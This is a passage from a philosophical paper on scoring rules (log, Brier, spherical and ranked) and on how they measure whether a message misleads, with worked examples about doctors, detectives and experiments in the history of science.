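We can illustrate the proof with the case where rain and wind are both on their way. The penalty is 1 for being completely wrong about a proposition and 0 for being completely right. Someone with a credence of 1/2 receives some penalty *h*, whether the proposition is true or false. If she became certain either way, she would expect a penalty of 1/2. Under a strictly proper score, she must expect a lower penalty from keeping her credence at 1/2 than from changing it, so *h* is less than 1/2.

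Suppose one forecaster is certain of rain alone, and another is evenly divided between rain alone and wind alone. These two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, so Proximity requires the certain forecaster to do at least as well. The forecasters have the same credences in propositions that have the same truth value under both hypotheses. On the rest, the certain forecaster is completely right about half, by weight, and completely wrong about the other half. The divided forecaster has a credence of 1/2 in each of them and receives a penalty of *h* on each. Since *h* is less than 1/2, the divided forecaster does better, which violates Proximity.

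The only way to avoid this result is to give no weight to any proposition on which the two hypotheses differ. Oddie requires equal weights for propositions that play the same role in the structure of the problem, which leaves only "both or neither" and its negation with any weight that matters. A forecaster who is evenly divided between rain alone and neither then receives a penalty of *h* on each of those two propositions, while the forecaster who is certain of rain alone is completely wrong about both. The divided forecaster again scores better, even though "neither" is the hypothesis furthest from the truth.

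This version of the proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum, that penalties have an upper limit, and that the weights don't depend on which hypothesis is true. Oddie extends the result to scores with unlimited penalties, such as the log score. He also extends it to weights that depend on which hypothesis is true, using a slightly stronger form of Proximity. He leaves open whether a score that isn't a weighted sum could satisfy the principle, though he isn't optimistic.

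Dunn replies that Proximity is false. Suppose it is both rainy and windy. A forecaster divides her credence equally among rain alone, wind alone and neither, and then becomes certain of rain alone. She is now right about rain but completely wrong about wind, and her Brier score, summed over rain and wind, worsens from 0.89 to 1. Dunn thinks she has committed herself too heavily to one specific falsehood, and says the same about cases where only the partition matters. If she had instead ruled out "neither" and divided her credence equally between the other two, her score would have improved to 0.5. So a proper score can improve as she moves closer to the truth and still penalise unwarranted certainty.

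I think Dunn's reply works for a measure of misleadingness. 

 

A message that makes someone certain of a falsehood does real damage, even if the falsehood is fairly close to the truth. Schoenfield adds a practical argument for penalising concentrated credence. If you may have to bet on a false proposition at any odds, you lose *x*²/2 on average by having a credence of *x* in it. So someone dividing a fixed amount of credence between two false propositions loses least by splitting it equally.

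Lewis and colleagues test the weighted scores on episodes from the history of science. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis showed that doctors could prevent many cases of childbed fever by washing their hands. He blamed particles from corpses, though the real cause was microbes. Lewis and colleagues imagine a scientist who starts with a credence of 0.192 that hands spread the disease and 0.01 that microbes cause it. Semmelweis's evidence raises the first credence to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The scientist's score worsens from 6.688 to 7.840 when every proposition is scored, but improves from 3.264 to 1.960 when all the weight is on the hands and microbes propositions and their negations.

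Foucault's experiment of 1850 worsens the score with or without weighting. The experiment counted against Newton's theory that light consists of particles and favoured Huygens's theory that it is a wave. In the reconstruction by Lewis and colleagues, light has features of both. The scientist's score for "light comes in discrete units", "light obeys a wave equation" and their negations worsens from 1.312 to 1.904. Lewis and colleagues consider the experiment clear progress, so they count this result against the score. But the scientist's credence that light comes in discrete units fell from 0.22 to 0.025, so the experiment misled him about that, even if it was valuable to physics.

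Their other objection, that some problems don't divide into separate propositions, is harder to answer. Physicists once thought that light was carried by a medium called the ether. The Michelson–Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, so either the earth drags the ether along or there is no ether. We can't score "the ether exists" and "the earth drags it" as independent questions, because the second doesn't arise if there is no ether.

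### Ordered quantities

Closeness is easier to define when the hypotheses are ordered. Suppose a drug's side effects could be absent, mild, moderate or severe, and are in fact absent. A doctor certain they are mild is closer to the truth than one certain they are severe, but the ordinary Brier score gives both doctors 2, and the log score gives both an infinite penalty.

Douven proves in *Scoring in Context* that any version of the Brier score is improper if it adopts the obvious remedy of penalising credence in a false hypothesis more heavily the further that hypothesis is from the truth. In his example, David thinks a student will get an A, B or C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Under one set of distance-based weights, he expects a penalty of 0.123 from these credences but only 0.118 from credences of 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306. If he switched to those, he would then expect a lower penalty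 from yet other credences. After 442 such steps, he would settle at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083. His colleagues would settle there too, whatever credences they started with.

Douven points out that an improper score can still be acceptable for judging people afterwards if they don't know about it in advance. But when the target is the full-information posterior, an improper score can produce negative gaps, as the absolute-difference rule did earlier. For example, if David's original credences were exactly what the evidence supported, a message that moved him to the second set would produce a gap of about −0.004.

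The ranked probability score avoids this problem. It adds up the credences from one end of the scale and compares each running total with the truth:

ranked score = Σ (credence in "at most *k*" − truth value of "at most *k*")²

where the sum runs over every category *k* except the last. In other words, it is a Brier score on "at most" propositions. For the side effects, these are "there are none", "they are at most mild" and "they are at most moderate". All three are true. The doctor who is certain of mild side effects is wrong only about the first, so she scores 1. The doctor who is certain of severe ones is wrong about all three and scores 3. Douven divides the total by the number of categories minus one, which would make the scores 1/3 and 1.

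The ranked score is strictly proper, because the running totals determine the credence in every category. To measure the gap from a target belief other than the truth, we replace the truth values with the target's running totals.

This score can differ from the others on whether a message was misleading at all. Suppose the doctor starts with a credence of 0.25 in each category. The company truthfully says that no patient had anything worse than a mild reaction. She takes this to imply that some patients did have mild reactions, and changes her credences to 0.2 for no reaction and 0.8 for a mild one.

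| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| Brier | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Ranked | 0.875 | 0.64 |

The announcement is misleading by the log and Brier scores, because it lowered her credence in the truth. It is helpful by the ranked score, because she no longer fears moderate or severe side effects. The ranked score seems right if she is deciding how closely to monitor her patients. If a patient asks whether there will be any side effects, only the first "at most" proposition matters, and her penalty on it rises from 0.56 to 0.64.

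Schoenfield also scores "at most" propositions. When two false categories are on the same side of the truth, giving the larger of two credences to the nearer category rather than the further one always improves your score. This doesn't always hold when the categories are on opposite sides. Suppose there are three planets, and you give credences of 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 to there being one, two, four and five. Your ranked score is 1.75. Swapping your credences in two and five would improve it to 1.68, although five is further from three than two is. The score improves because you were far too confident that there were fewer than three planets, and the swap lowers that credence from 0.96 to 0.92.

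Schoenfield shows that scoring every range, such as "between mild and moderate", works badly. With four categories there are ten ranges. If the drug has no side effects, a doctor who is certain that they are mild is wrong about four of these ranges, while a doctor who is certain that they are moderate is wrong about six, the same number as one who is certain that they are severe. Moderate and severe get the same score because categories in the middle of the scale belong to more ranges than those at the ends.

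The ranked score weights every step on the scale equally. If going from moderate to severe is much worse than going from none to mild, we can give more weight to "at most moderate", and the score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive. Adding categories also changes the weights. If the student gets a C, David's ranked score is 0.37 before dividing. If the scale also had a C+ that he thought impossible, his score would be 0.73, because he would be wrong about one more cut-off. A company could make an error about mild reactions look trivial by splitting the severe end of the scale into many grades and averaging over all of them.

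Many sets of hypotheses, such as lists of possible diagnoses, have no natural order, but some hypotheses in a set are still more alike than others. Schoenfield left open whether a proper score can always reward closeness to the truth for such sets. McCutcheon's *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* constructs a strictly proper score that does so for any finite set of hypotheses and any measure of the distances between them. Mărginean's *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (2026) also defends combining accuracy and truthlikeness, in response to Oddie's argument against it.

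McCutcheon's method takes each pair of hypotheses in turn, merges them into one, and calculates the log score for the resulting partition. It then adds up these scores, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. When a pair includes the truth, the score for that partition doesn't penalize the receiver for confusing the two, so the total penalizes the receiver less for confusing the truth with a similar hypothesis than with a dissimilar one.

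We can apply this to the side effects with a weight of 1/(1 + distance) for each pair, counting one step on the scale as a distance of 1. If the drug has no side effects, a doctor with credences of 0.5 in none, 0.4 in mild and 0.1 in severe scores 1.34. With 0.1 in mild and 0.4 in severe instead, she scores 1.44. The ordinary log score is 0.69 in both cases. For diagnoses, someone would have to supply the distances, for example by asking how much harm a patient would suffer if a doctor treated one illness as the other.

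## Choosing the scoring rule: how log, Brier and spherical scores differ

After choosing which propositions to score, we need a rule for scoring them. Most people who study scoring rules agree that the rule should be strictly proper, but infinitely many rules are, and Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, notes that there is no clear criterion for choosing among them. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two forecasting tournaments that use different rules, Good Judgement Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score.

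### The spherical score

A third common rule, the spherical score, comes from psychology:

spherical score = 1 − (credence in the true hypothesis) ÷ √(sum of the squares of all the credences)

We can draw someone's credences as an arrow, with one coordinate for each hypothesis. The fraction is then the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the arrow for the truth. The score is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, which happens when she gives the truth no credence.

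Someone who holds the target belief *t* expects *q* to score 1 − Σ*tq*/√Σ*q*², and expects *t* itself to score 1 − √Σ*t*². Subtracting gives the divergence:

D(*t*, *q*) = √Σ*t*² × (1 − cosine of the angle between *t* and *q*)

The credulous doctor went from 0.5 to 0.9 when the evidence supported 0.25, which raises the spherical gap from 0.083 to 0.459. All three rules therefore count the drug company's announcement as misleading, but they differ in ways that matter for other messages.

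| | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible score | Infinite | 2 | 1 |
| Does it matter how credence is divided among false hypotheses? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is D(*t*, *q*) always equal to D(*q*, *t*)? | No | Yes | No |

### Credence in the false hypotheses

When there are only two hypotheses, a person's credence in the true one fixes her credence in the other, so the three rules always agree about which of two beliefs is worse if the target is the truth. With three or more hypotheses, they can disagree.

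Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses, and a doctor gives a probability of 0.4 to the right one and 0.3 to each of the others. A message then persuades her to give 0.6 to one of the wrong illnesses and nothing to the other, while still giving 0.4 to the right one. Her log score stays at 0.92, so by that rule the message didn't mislead her. Her Brier score worsens from 0.54 to 0.72, and her spherical score from 0.31 to 0.45.

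Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found that such disagreements are common in practice. Students on a Stanford course took a 15-question exam in which they gave a probability to each of four answers. Over five years and 1,030 students, the three rules ranked the total marks almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.99. But on one question, under either of the rules other than log, nearly a third of the class would have scored worse than someone who gave the right answer a lower probability.

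McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* argues that a score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. In one example, someone tosses a coin and then rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die, if rolled, has a 1/3 chance of landing six, and Beatrice thinks the chance is 1/2. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135 (lower is better), so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that was not rolled.

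Anyone persuaded by this has to use the log score. Suppose the penalty is a function *f* of the credence in the true hypothesis. If a person moves a tiny amount of credence from one hypothesis to another, her expected penalty changes in proportion to *p*₁*f*′(*p*₁) − *p*₂*f*′(*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are her credences in the two. Under a strictly proper rule this difference must be zero, because she expects her own credences to do best. With at least three hypotheses, the difference must be zero for every pair of credences that add up to less than 1, so *x* · *f*′(*x*) is the same for every *x*. Only a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant, has that property. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published this result in 1966, and McCutcheon proved that it holds without assuming that *f* is smooth.

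Amy's complaint is a good one if we want to know who predicted the coin better. It is less convincing for the doctor, who at a probability of 0.6 may start treating an illness the patient doesn't have. Dunn's objection to committing too heavily to one falsehood also applies to the doctor. How we settle this disagreement also determines whether a true message that rules out a false hypothesis can ever mislead.

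### Large and small credences

The choice of rule can also change which of two messages counts as more damaging, even when each message concerns a single proposition. Suppose one advertisement lowers a doctor's credence in a true warning about liver damage from 0.5 to 0.1, and another lowers her credence in a true warning about heart failure from 0.02 to 0.001. The advertisements worsen her score by the following amounts, where the Brier score counts only her credence in the warning.

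| Fall in credence | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 to 0.001 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The second advertisement is almost twice as bad as the first by the log score, but only about a fifteenth as bad by the Brier score. The log score depends on ratios, and the second advertisement divided her credence by 20 while the first divided it by 5. The Brier score depends on differences, and a credence of 0.02 can fall by at most 0.02.

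Rescaling the rules doesn't remove the conflict. Bickel suggests rescaling them so that they agree on the scores of two people, one who is certain of the truth and one who divides her credence evenly. If we do this by dividing each figure by the score for even odds, the penalty for the first fall is 2.3 on the log score, 2.2 on the Brier score and 2.0 on the spherical score. For the second, the penalties are 4.3, 0.15 and 0.07. The rules nearly agree about the liver warning, so the conflict comes almost entirely from how they score credences close to zero.

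According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D'Agostino and Sinigaglia argue for the Brier score by assuming that inaccuracy depends on differences between credences and truth values. The entry also raises the question of why inaccuracy shouldn't depend on ratios instead. If ratios replace differences throughout the argument, it permits a version of the log score.

### Errors on either side of an uncertain target

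When the target is the full-information posterior, whether a message improves or worsens the score can depend on the scoring rule, even with only two hypotheses. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 that a drug works. A doctor starts at 0.1, and a message raises her credence to 0.55. The table includes 0.5 for comparison.

| Doctor's credence | KL gap | Brier gap | Spherical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
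| 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.080 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| 0.55 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.086 |

By the log score the message helped her, because the KL gap fell. By the other two rules it misled her.

In the first two rows, credences of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally far from the target of 0.3, so they have the same Brier gap. But 0.1 is closer to certainty, so the log score penalises it more than 0.5, while the spherical score penalises it less. Machete proved that this holds whenever two beliefs about a yes-or-no question miss the target by the same amount in opposite directions, unless the target is even odds or the error is large enough to take one of them to certainty or beyond.

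The log score can therefore favour a slightly larger error if that error is on the less certain side. In this example, the log and Brier scores disagree in the same way about any message that moves the doctor to 0.55 from a starting point between 0.05 and about 0.11.

The scores can also disagree in the other direction. The report of three negative trials misled the credulous doctor by the log score but helped her by the Brier score. The spherical score again agrees with the Brier score, since her gap falls from 0.083 to 0.032.

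### Which way round to measure KL divergence

The log score is the source of KL(*t*‖*q*), which averages over the states using the target's credences as weights. Some people put the two beliefs the other way round:

KL(*q*‖*t*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · ln(*q*(*x*)/*t*(*x*))

Swapping the order of the two beliefs in the divergence gives the extra inaccuracy that the receiver would expect from the target belief. For the doctor who moved from 0.1 to 0.55 when the evidence supported 0.3, this quantity rises from 0.116 to 0.135, so the swap changes the verdict from helpful to misleading. The receiver's credences are a poor choice of weights for judging the damage because she may be badly misinformed.

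The reversed divergence, KL(*q*‖*t*), also fails when the target is the truth. Each false hypothesis then has a credence of zero, so the divergence involves dividing by zero. It is infinite for every reader who is at all uncertain, and so can't show whether a message made any of them worse off. Suppose a doctor's credence is 0.5. The reversed divergence is 2.76 nats if the evidence supports 0.999 and 6.21 nats if it supports 0.999999, and it grows without limit as the evidence approaches proof. KL(*t*‖*q*) approaches 0.69 nats, which is the doctor's log score.

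KL(*t*‖*q*) can be infinite as well, but only when the receiver has ruled out an outcome that is possible given the evidence. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.25 that a drug works, and an advertisement makes a doctor certain that it works, her KL gap is infinite and her Brier gap is 1.125. One such doctor in a survey of a thousand makes the average KL gap infinite, so researchers may move reports of 0 and 1 slightly inwards. If she was already certain before she saw the advertisement, the change in her KL gap is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

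The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this feature in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). In passages that McCutcheon quotes, Selten says the log score makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable. He also points out that we rarely have good theoretical reasons to choose a probability of 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, though the log score can make that choice decisive.

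McCutcheon replies that someone who gives the truth a credence of zero deserves an infinite penalty, because in theory she would keep taking and losing bets against it forever. Even a little doubt would make her penalty manageable. If she gave the truth a probability of one in a trillion, it would be about 40 bits, or 28 nats. This is a fair defence of the log rule for an ideal reasoner. But a real doctor who says she is 100% sure probably wouldn't accept those bets, so her infinite score may reflect how she answers questions more than what she believes.

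### Whether the distance should be symmetric

Pettigrew has argued that the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy. As Dunn sets out the argument, we have a strong intuition that inaccuracy is the distance between a person's credences and the ideal ones, but no intuition about which of the two to measure from. Pettigrew says we would expect to have such an intuition if the right measure gave different answers in the two directions. So the measure should be symmetric, and the Brier score's divergence is the only symmetric one he considers.

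Dunn answers that having no intuition about the direction isn't evidence that the direction doesn't matter. He adds that credences and truth values are different kinds of thing. A symmetric measure has to put a credence of 0.7 in a claim as far from a world where the claim is true as complete confidence in the claim is from a strange world where it is only 0.7 true. Dunn sees no reason why the two distances should be equal.

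This second reply works less well when the target is the full-information posterior, because we are then comparing two sets of credences. Selten's argument for symmetry applies directly to that case. If one of two theories is right but we don't know which, Selten thinks it is only fair that the wrong one receive the same penalty either way. Joyce finds this convincing, at least when we set aside how informative the propositions are.

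But someone measuring misleadingness knows which belief is the target, and has a reason to treat the two cases differently. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 and a doctor's belief is 0.999. She has almost ruled out something that has an even chance of being true. If the evidence supports 0.999 and her belief is 0.5, she is missing strong evidence but hasn't ruled anything out. The Brier gap is 0.498 in both cases. The KL gap is 2.76 nats in the first and 0.69 in the second, which fits the common view that misleading someone is worse than leaving her ignorant.

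Pettigrew no longer relies on symmetry alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a later argument, by Williams and Pettigrew, that starts from a test of calibration. If several people each give a single credence to every proposition on a list, the most accurate should be the one whose credence equals the proportion of the propositions that are true. Together with two technical conditions, this test allows every continuous strictly proper rule that adds up scores for separate propositions, so it doesn't favour the Brier score over the log or spherical score.

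Joyce gives another reason to like the Brier score, which is that it splits into two parts. Suppose a reader gives a credence of 0.8 to each of ten claims, and five are true. Her average Brier penalty is 0.34. Of this, 0.09 is the squared difference between 0.8 and the actual proportion of 0.5, and 0.25 measures her failure to separate the true claims from the false ones. The split helps a regulator see what kind of mistake readers are making. But the log score has a similar split. Her average log penalty is 0.916, made up of 0.223 for the wrong proportion and 0.693 for failing to separate the claims.

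### The decisions that depend on a belief

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) starts from what people use their credences for, whereas the arguments so far have been about what accuracy is.

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home has a utility of −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is *x*, she expects *x* − 2 from taking it and −4*x* from leaving it, so she should take it when *x* is above 2/5. Her choice depends only on which side of 2/5 her credence is on, so a score based on this decision alone would treat credences of 0.41 and 0.99 as equally good.

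Alice may use the same credence for many other decisions, each with its own threshold. Let *m*(*c*) be the weight on decisions with threshold *c*, which combines how likely she is to face them with how much is at stake. Averaging her losses over all of them gives

penalty if the proposition is true = ∫ (1 − *c*) · *m*(*c*) d*c*, from *x* to 1

penalty if it is false = ∫ *c* · *m*(*c*) d*c*, from 0 to *x*

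Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that this always produces a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if the weight is positive almost everywhere. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule comes from some set of weights. So choosing a rule amounts to saying which decisions we expect people to face.

| Rule | Weight on threshold *c* | Weight at 0.01 compared with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
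| Log | 1/[*c*(1 − *c*)] | 25 times as much |
| Brier | The same for every *c* | The same |
| Spherical | 1/[*c*² + (1 − *c*)²]^(3/2) | About a third as much |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) draws a similar contrast between people who collect forecasts. Those who choose the log rule especially value precision near 0 and 1, while those who choose the Brier rule value precision more evenly across the probability range.

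This explains the earlier disagreements. The fall from 0.02 to 0.001 only affects decisions with thresholds between the two, such as whether to order a cheap scan for a rare but fatal condition. The log score weights these decisions heavily. The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 affects decisions such as whether to start an unpleasant treatment.

The same reasoning works for gaps. If the evidence supports *t* but a doctor acts on *q*, she makes the wrong choice whenever a threshold *c* lies between them, and her expected loss is the distance from *c* to *t*. So

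gap = ∫ |*c* − *t*| · *m*(*c*) d*c*, over the thresholds between *t* and *q*

Whether the message helps the doctor who went from 0.1 to 0.55, when the evidence supported 0.3, depends on the drug. If it is cheap and safe, she might prescribe it at any credence above 0.2, so the message corrects her mistake of withholding it. If it has nasty side effects, her threshold might be 0.4, so she was right to withhold it and the message leads her to prescribe it wrongly. The wrong decision has an expected loss of 0.1 in both cases, but she makes it before the message in the first and after it in the second. Under the log score, the message counts as helpful because lower thresholds get more weight.

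If we know which decisions readers face, we can build a scoring rule for those decisions. Suppose doctors' thresholds for prescribing a drug are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. If we give thresholds in that range a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, the message raises the doctor's gap from 0.005 to 0.031, so it misled her. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives a credence of 0.7 the same score as certainty. Adding a small weight everywhere else makes it strictly proper.

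Levinstein's approach assumes that people maximise expected utility and that their choices don't affect whether the proposition is true. The second assumption is reasonable for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, but not for a depositor deciding whether to join a run on a bank. The approach also makes the value of accuracy depend on its practical uses, a view many philosophers reject. They could still use the theorem to find out which decisions their preferred rule favours.

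### Which rule to use

The log score suits messages about rare dangers, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand should affect what people do. It is also the natural choice for measuring withheld information in nats. But it continues to penalise differences between very small probabilities, which usually stop mattering below some point. In Levinstein's example of a house fire, he would pay very different amounts for insurance at a credence of 0.01 and at 0.0001, but he would act in much the same way at one in a million as at one in ten million.

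The Brier score is a better default when readers face many kinds of decisions or when nobody knows what they will decide. Levinstein shows that it is exactly right for someone offered a bet at a price chosen at random. Its upper limit also makes it practical for surveys in which some readers claim to be certain. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that it may be suitable when overconfidence is less dangerous. It is therefore a poor choice for an advertisement that hides a one-in-fifty risk of death, because misleading readers about a risk that small would hardly change the score.

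The spherical score suits choices between two options where people act on whichever hypothesis seems more likely. Levinstein thinks it is roughly right for predictions of rain, since decisions about umbrellas and picnics tend to depend on whether rain is more likely than not.

The spherical score, however, behaves oddly at low credences. Joyce imagines someone with a credence of 0.1 that a ball drawn from an urn is black, when it is in fact black. A pill would move her credence to 0.09 or 0.11 at random. On average, the pill would make her less accurate by the log and Brier scores, but very slightly more accurate by the spherical score. A company whose messages randomly nudged doctors' credences in an unlikely truth up or down could therefore appear to be informing them. This is a good reason not to use the spherical score to rank messages about improbable side effects, even if it works well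 for judging whether a drug is more likely than not to help.

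## Does a true message that rules out a falsehood ever mislead?

A true message that rules out a falsehood can leave its reader with less accurate beliefs than before, as measured by some common scoring rules. This can happen even when the message only removes a mistaken suspicion and doesn't ask the reader to accept anything else.

Lewis and Fallis illustrate this with a murder that Tom committed. A detective knows that the culprit is Tom, Dick or Harry, and starts with a credence of 1/7 that Tom did it and 3/7 for each of the others. She then learns that Harry is innocent, from evidence that has no bearing on the other two. This is an eliminating message, meaning a true message that rules out one false hypothesis and leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. She still thinks Dick is three times as likely as Tom to be guilty, so her credences become 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick.

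| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.946 | 1.386 |
| Spherical | 0.771 | 0.684 |
| Brier | 1.102 | 1.125 |

By the log and spherical scores the message helped her, but by the Brier score it misled her slightly. We can see why by splitting the Brier score into two factors:

Brier score = *F*² × (1 + *C*)

*F* is her total credence in false hypotheses, and *C* measures how concentrated that credence is. *C* is the sum of the squares of each false hypothesis's share of *F*, so it is 1/2 when two falsehoods have equal shares and 1 when one falsehood has all of *F*. Ruling out Harry lowered *F* from 6/7 to 3/4 but raised *C* from 1/2 to 1. The second factor, 1 + *C*, therefore grew by a third. *F*² would have had to fall by 25% to offset this, but it fell by only 23%.

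### The argument that eliminating a falsehood always helps

Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier score does not measure accuracy. Their argument has five steps.

1. A measure of accuracy has to give the right verdict on what actually happened to someone's beliefs. Strict propriety doesn't guarantee this, because it only concerns the scores that people expect.
2. The detective's credence in one falsehood, that Harry did it, fell from 3/7 to zero, which is an improvement.
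3. Her credences in Tom and Dick both rose by a factor of 7/4. Credence is a measure of relative confidence, so this change is neither good nor bad.
4. An improvement combined with a neutral change is an improvement.
5. Her Brier score got worse, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

They call the general principle Elimination. If two people's credences have the same ratios, except that one person has ruled out a falsehood, that person's beliefs are more accurate. Dunn discusses a broader version, in which lowering one's credence in a falsehood without ruling it out is also an improvement, as long as the other credences keep their ratios.

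Lewis and Fallis think the best evidence for Elimination comes from science, which makes much of its progress by ruling things out. Suppose a scientist considers ten false hypotheses and one true one, and thinks each false one is three times as likely as the true one. Experiments then rule out the false hypotheses one at a time. When *n* are left, her Brier score is 9*n*(*n* + 1)/(3*n* + 1)².

| False hypotheses left | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
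|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1.030 | 1.055 | 1.102 | 1.125 | 0 |
| Log score | 3.43 | 2.77 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 0 |

The first nine experiments mislead her according to the Brier score and only the tenth helps, but all ten help according to the log score.

A defender of the Brier score can answer that the detective was just unlucky. Conditionalization maximises expected accuracy, and by her own new credences she expects the news about Harry to have improved her Brier score by 0.298. She thinks Dick is probably guilty, and if he were, the improvement would have been 0.406, so the defender can say that the small loss if Tom did it was a risk worth taking.

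Lewis and Fallis reply that the evidence about Harry differs from unlucky evidence. If a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, the result favours the false hypothesis that the coin is biased towards heads over the true hypothesis that it is fair. The evidence about Harry is infallible, since it could not have turned up if he were guilty, and it doesn't favour Dick over Tom. Lewis and Fallis challenge their opponents to explain how it could have misled her.

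They also argue that strict propriety can't settle the matter because it is too easy to satisfy. A version of the Brier score could give a weight of 1 to the proposition that squirrels eat nuts and one in a million to every other proposition. It would be strictly proper, but nobody would consider it a measure of how accurate someone's beliefs are overall.

The log score over a partition always agrees with Elimination. If the reader's credence in the eliminated hypothesis was *e*, her score improves by −ln(1 − *e*), which is 0.560 nats for the detective. McCutcheon explains the idea with a guessing game. If you are trying to guess a number from 1 to 1,024 and learn that it is above 256, your credence in the right number rises from 1/1,024 to 1/768. Your score improves by 0.415 bits, and any other true answer that only narrows the range would also improve it.

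So far we have compared the detective's credences with the truth. Suppose we instead compare them with the full-information posterior, meaning the credences that the speaker's full evidence supports, and that this posterior also rules out Harry. Ruling out Harry still shrinks the detective's KL gap by 0.560 nats, however the posterior divides the probability between Tom and Dick. Her Brier gap does depend on that division, and it grows only if the posterior gives Tom a probability above 0.946. By either rule, then, a speaker who can clear Harry but knows little about the other two would not count as misleading the detective.

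### Scoring each suspect separately

The log score avoids the problem only when we apply it to the partition as a whole, as the example of the three infections showed. The summed version can worsen by much more than it did there. Suppose another detective learns that Harry is innocent, and her credences in Tom, Dick and Harry go from 1/10, 8/10 and 1/10 to 1/9, 8/9 and 0. If we add up the log penalties for each man's guilt, her total worsens from 4.02 to 4.39. Her penalty falls by 0.105 for Tom and 0.105 for Harry but rises by 0.588 for Dick.

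Adding up spherical scores doesn't work either. In the original case, the total worsens from 1.24 to 1.37.

Lewis and Fallis prove that the problem affects every strictly proper score of this kind whose penalties are continuous and treat truth and falsity alike. Suppose Tom is guilty, but a detective gives him no credence. As in Oddie's proof, strict propriety means that her score worsens if she goes from dividing her credence evenly between Dick and Harry to being certain that Dick did it. Now give her a minuscule credence in Tom's guilt at the start. Her scores hardly change, so a message that rules out Harry still worsens her score, even though it raises her credence in the truth.

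Lewis and Fallis also amended their principle because of the case where she gives Tom no credence. Dunn had pointed out that the original version counted a move from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) as an improvement, though it only makes her certain of a falsehood. The amended version counts this move as neutral and requires an improvement only when she gives the truth some credence.

In an earlier draft, Lewis and Fallis suggested adding up the penalties for true propositions only, because they thought an eliminating message raises a person's credence in every true proposition. But "Tom or Harry did it" is true, and the first detective's credence in it falls from 4/7 to 1/4. With three suspects and log penalties, their method gives the same total as scoring each suspect separately, so it fails in the same cases. The example also answers their challenge, at least in part, because the detective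 used to think, correctly, that Dick was more likely than not to be innocent, and now she thinks he is probably guilty.

### How often a correction worsens the score

Lewis and colleagues argue that such cases are common in the history of science. Their main example is the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887. They imagine a physicist who has credence 0.04 in the truth, that there is no ether, and 0.48 each in a stationary ether and an ether that the earth drags along. The experiment rules out the stationary ether, which raises her confidence in the dragged one to about 92% and worsens her Brier score from 1.38 to 1.69. Lewis and colleagues find it very implausible that one of the most famous experiments in physics was an epistemic mishap.

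They contrast it with an experiment that did mislead people. In 1748 Needham and Buffon boiled gravy in sealed containers and later saw tiny organisms moving in it, which seemed to show that life could arise spontaneously. They were probably watching the random motion of dead bacteria. Their result supported a false hypothesis without ruling out another false one or raising anyone's credence in the truth.

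In the Michelson–Morley case, a critic can blame the worse score on the physicist's new confidence in the dragged ether. Lewis and colleagues therefore offer a case where nobody ends up confident in a falsehood. A scientist in 1999 gives a credence of 0.45 to autism having environmental causes other than the MMR vaccine, 0.5 to a purely genetic origin, and 0.05 to the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues take the first hypothesis to be true, and report that her Brier score worsens from 0.555 to 0.562 when studies rule out the vaccine.

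This rise comes from rounding her final credences to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, her score is 0.554, a slight improvement. Starting her at 0.44, 0.51 and 0.05 repairs the example, since her score then worsens from 0.5762 to 0.5764. Lewis and colleagues also describe a case with eleven hypotheses that holds without rounding. The scientist gives 0.095 to the truth, 0.1 to each of nine falsehoods and 0.005 to a tenth. Ruling out the tenth worsens her score from 0.90905 to 0.90907.

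These examples show that a correction can worsen the Brier score without making anyone confident in a falsehood, but the effects are far too small for a survey to detect. With three hypotheses, a message that rules out one falsehood can worsen the score by at most 0.01 if the reader ends up no more than 60% confident in the remaining falsehood. The limit rises to 0.09 at 75% confidence and 0.38 at 95%. The critic is therefore right about the large penalties, which all involve a reader who has become very confident in something false.

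Lewis and colleagues plot the starting credences for which ruling out a falsehood worsens the Brier score. With three hypotheses, these make up about 32% of all possible starting credences, counting every combination equally. Real readers' credences aren't spread evenly, so this figure doesn't estimate how often corrections worsen real readers' scores.

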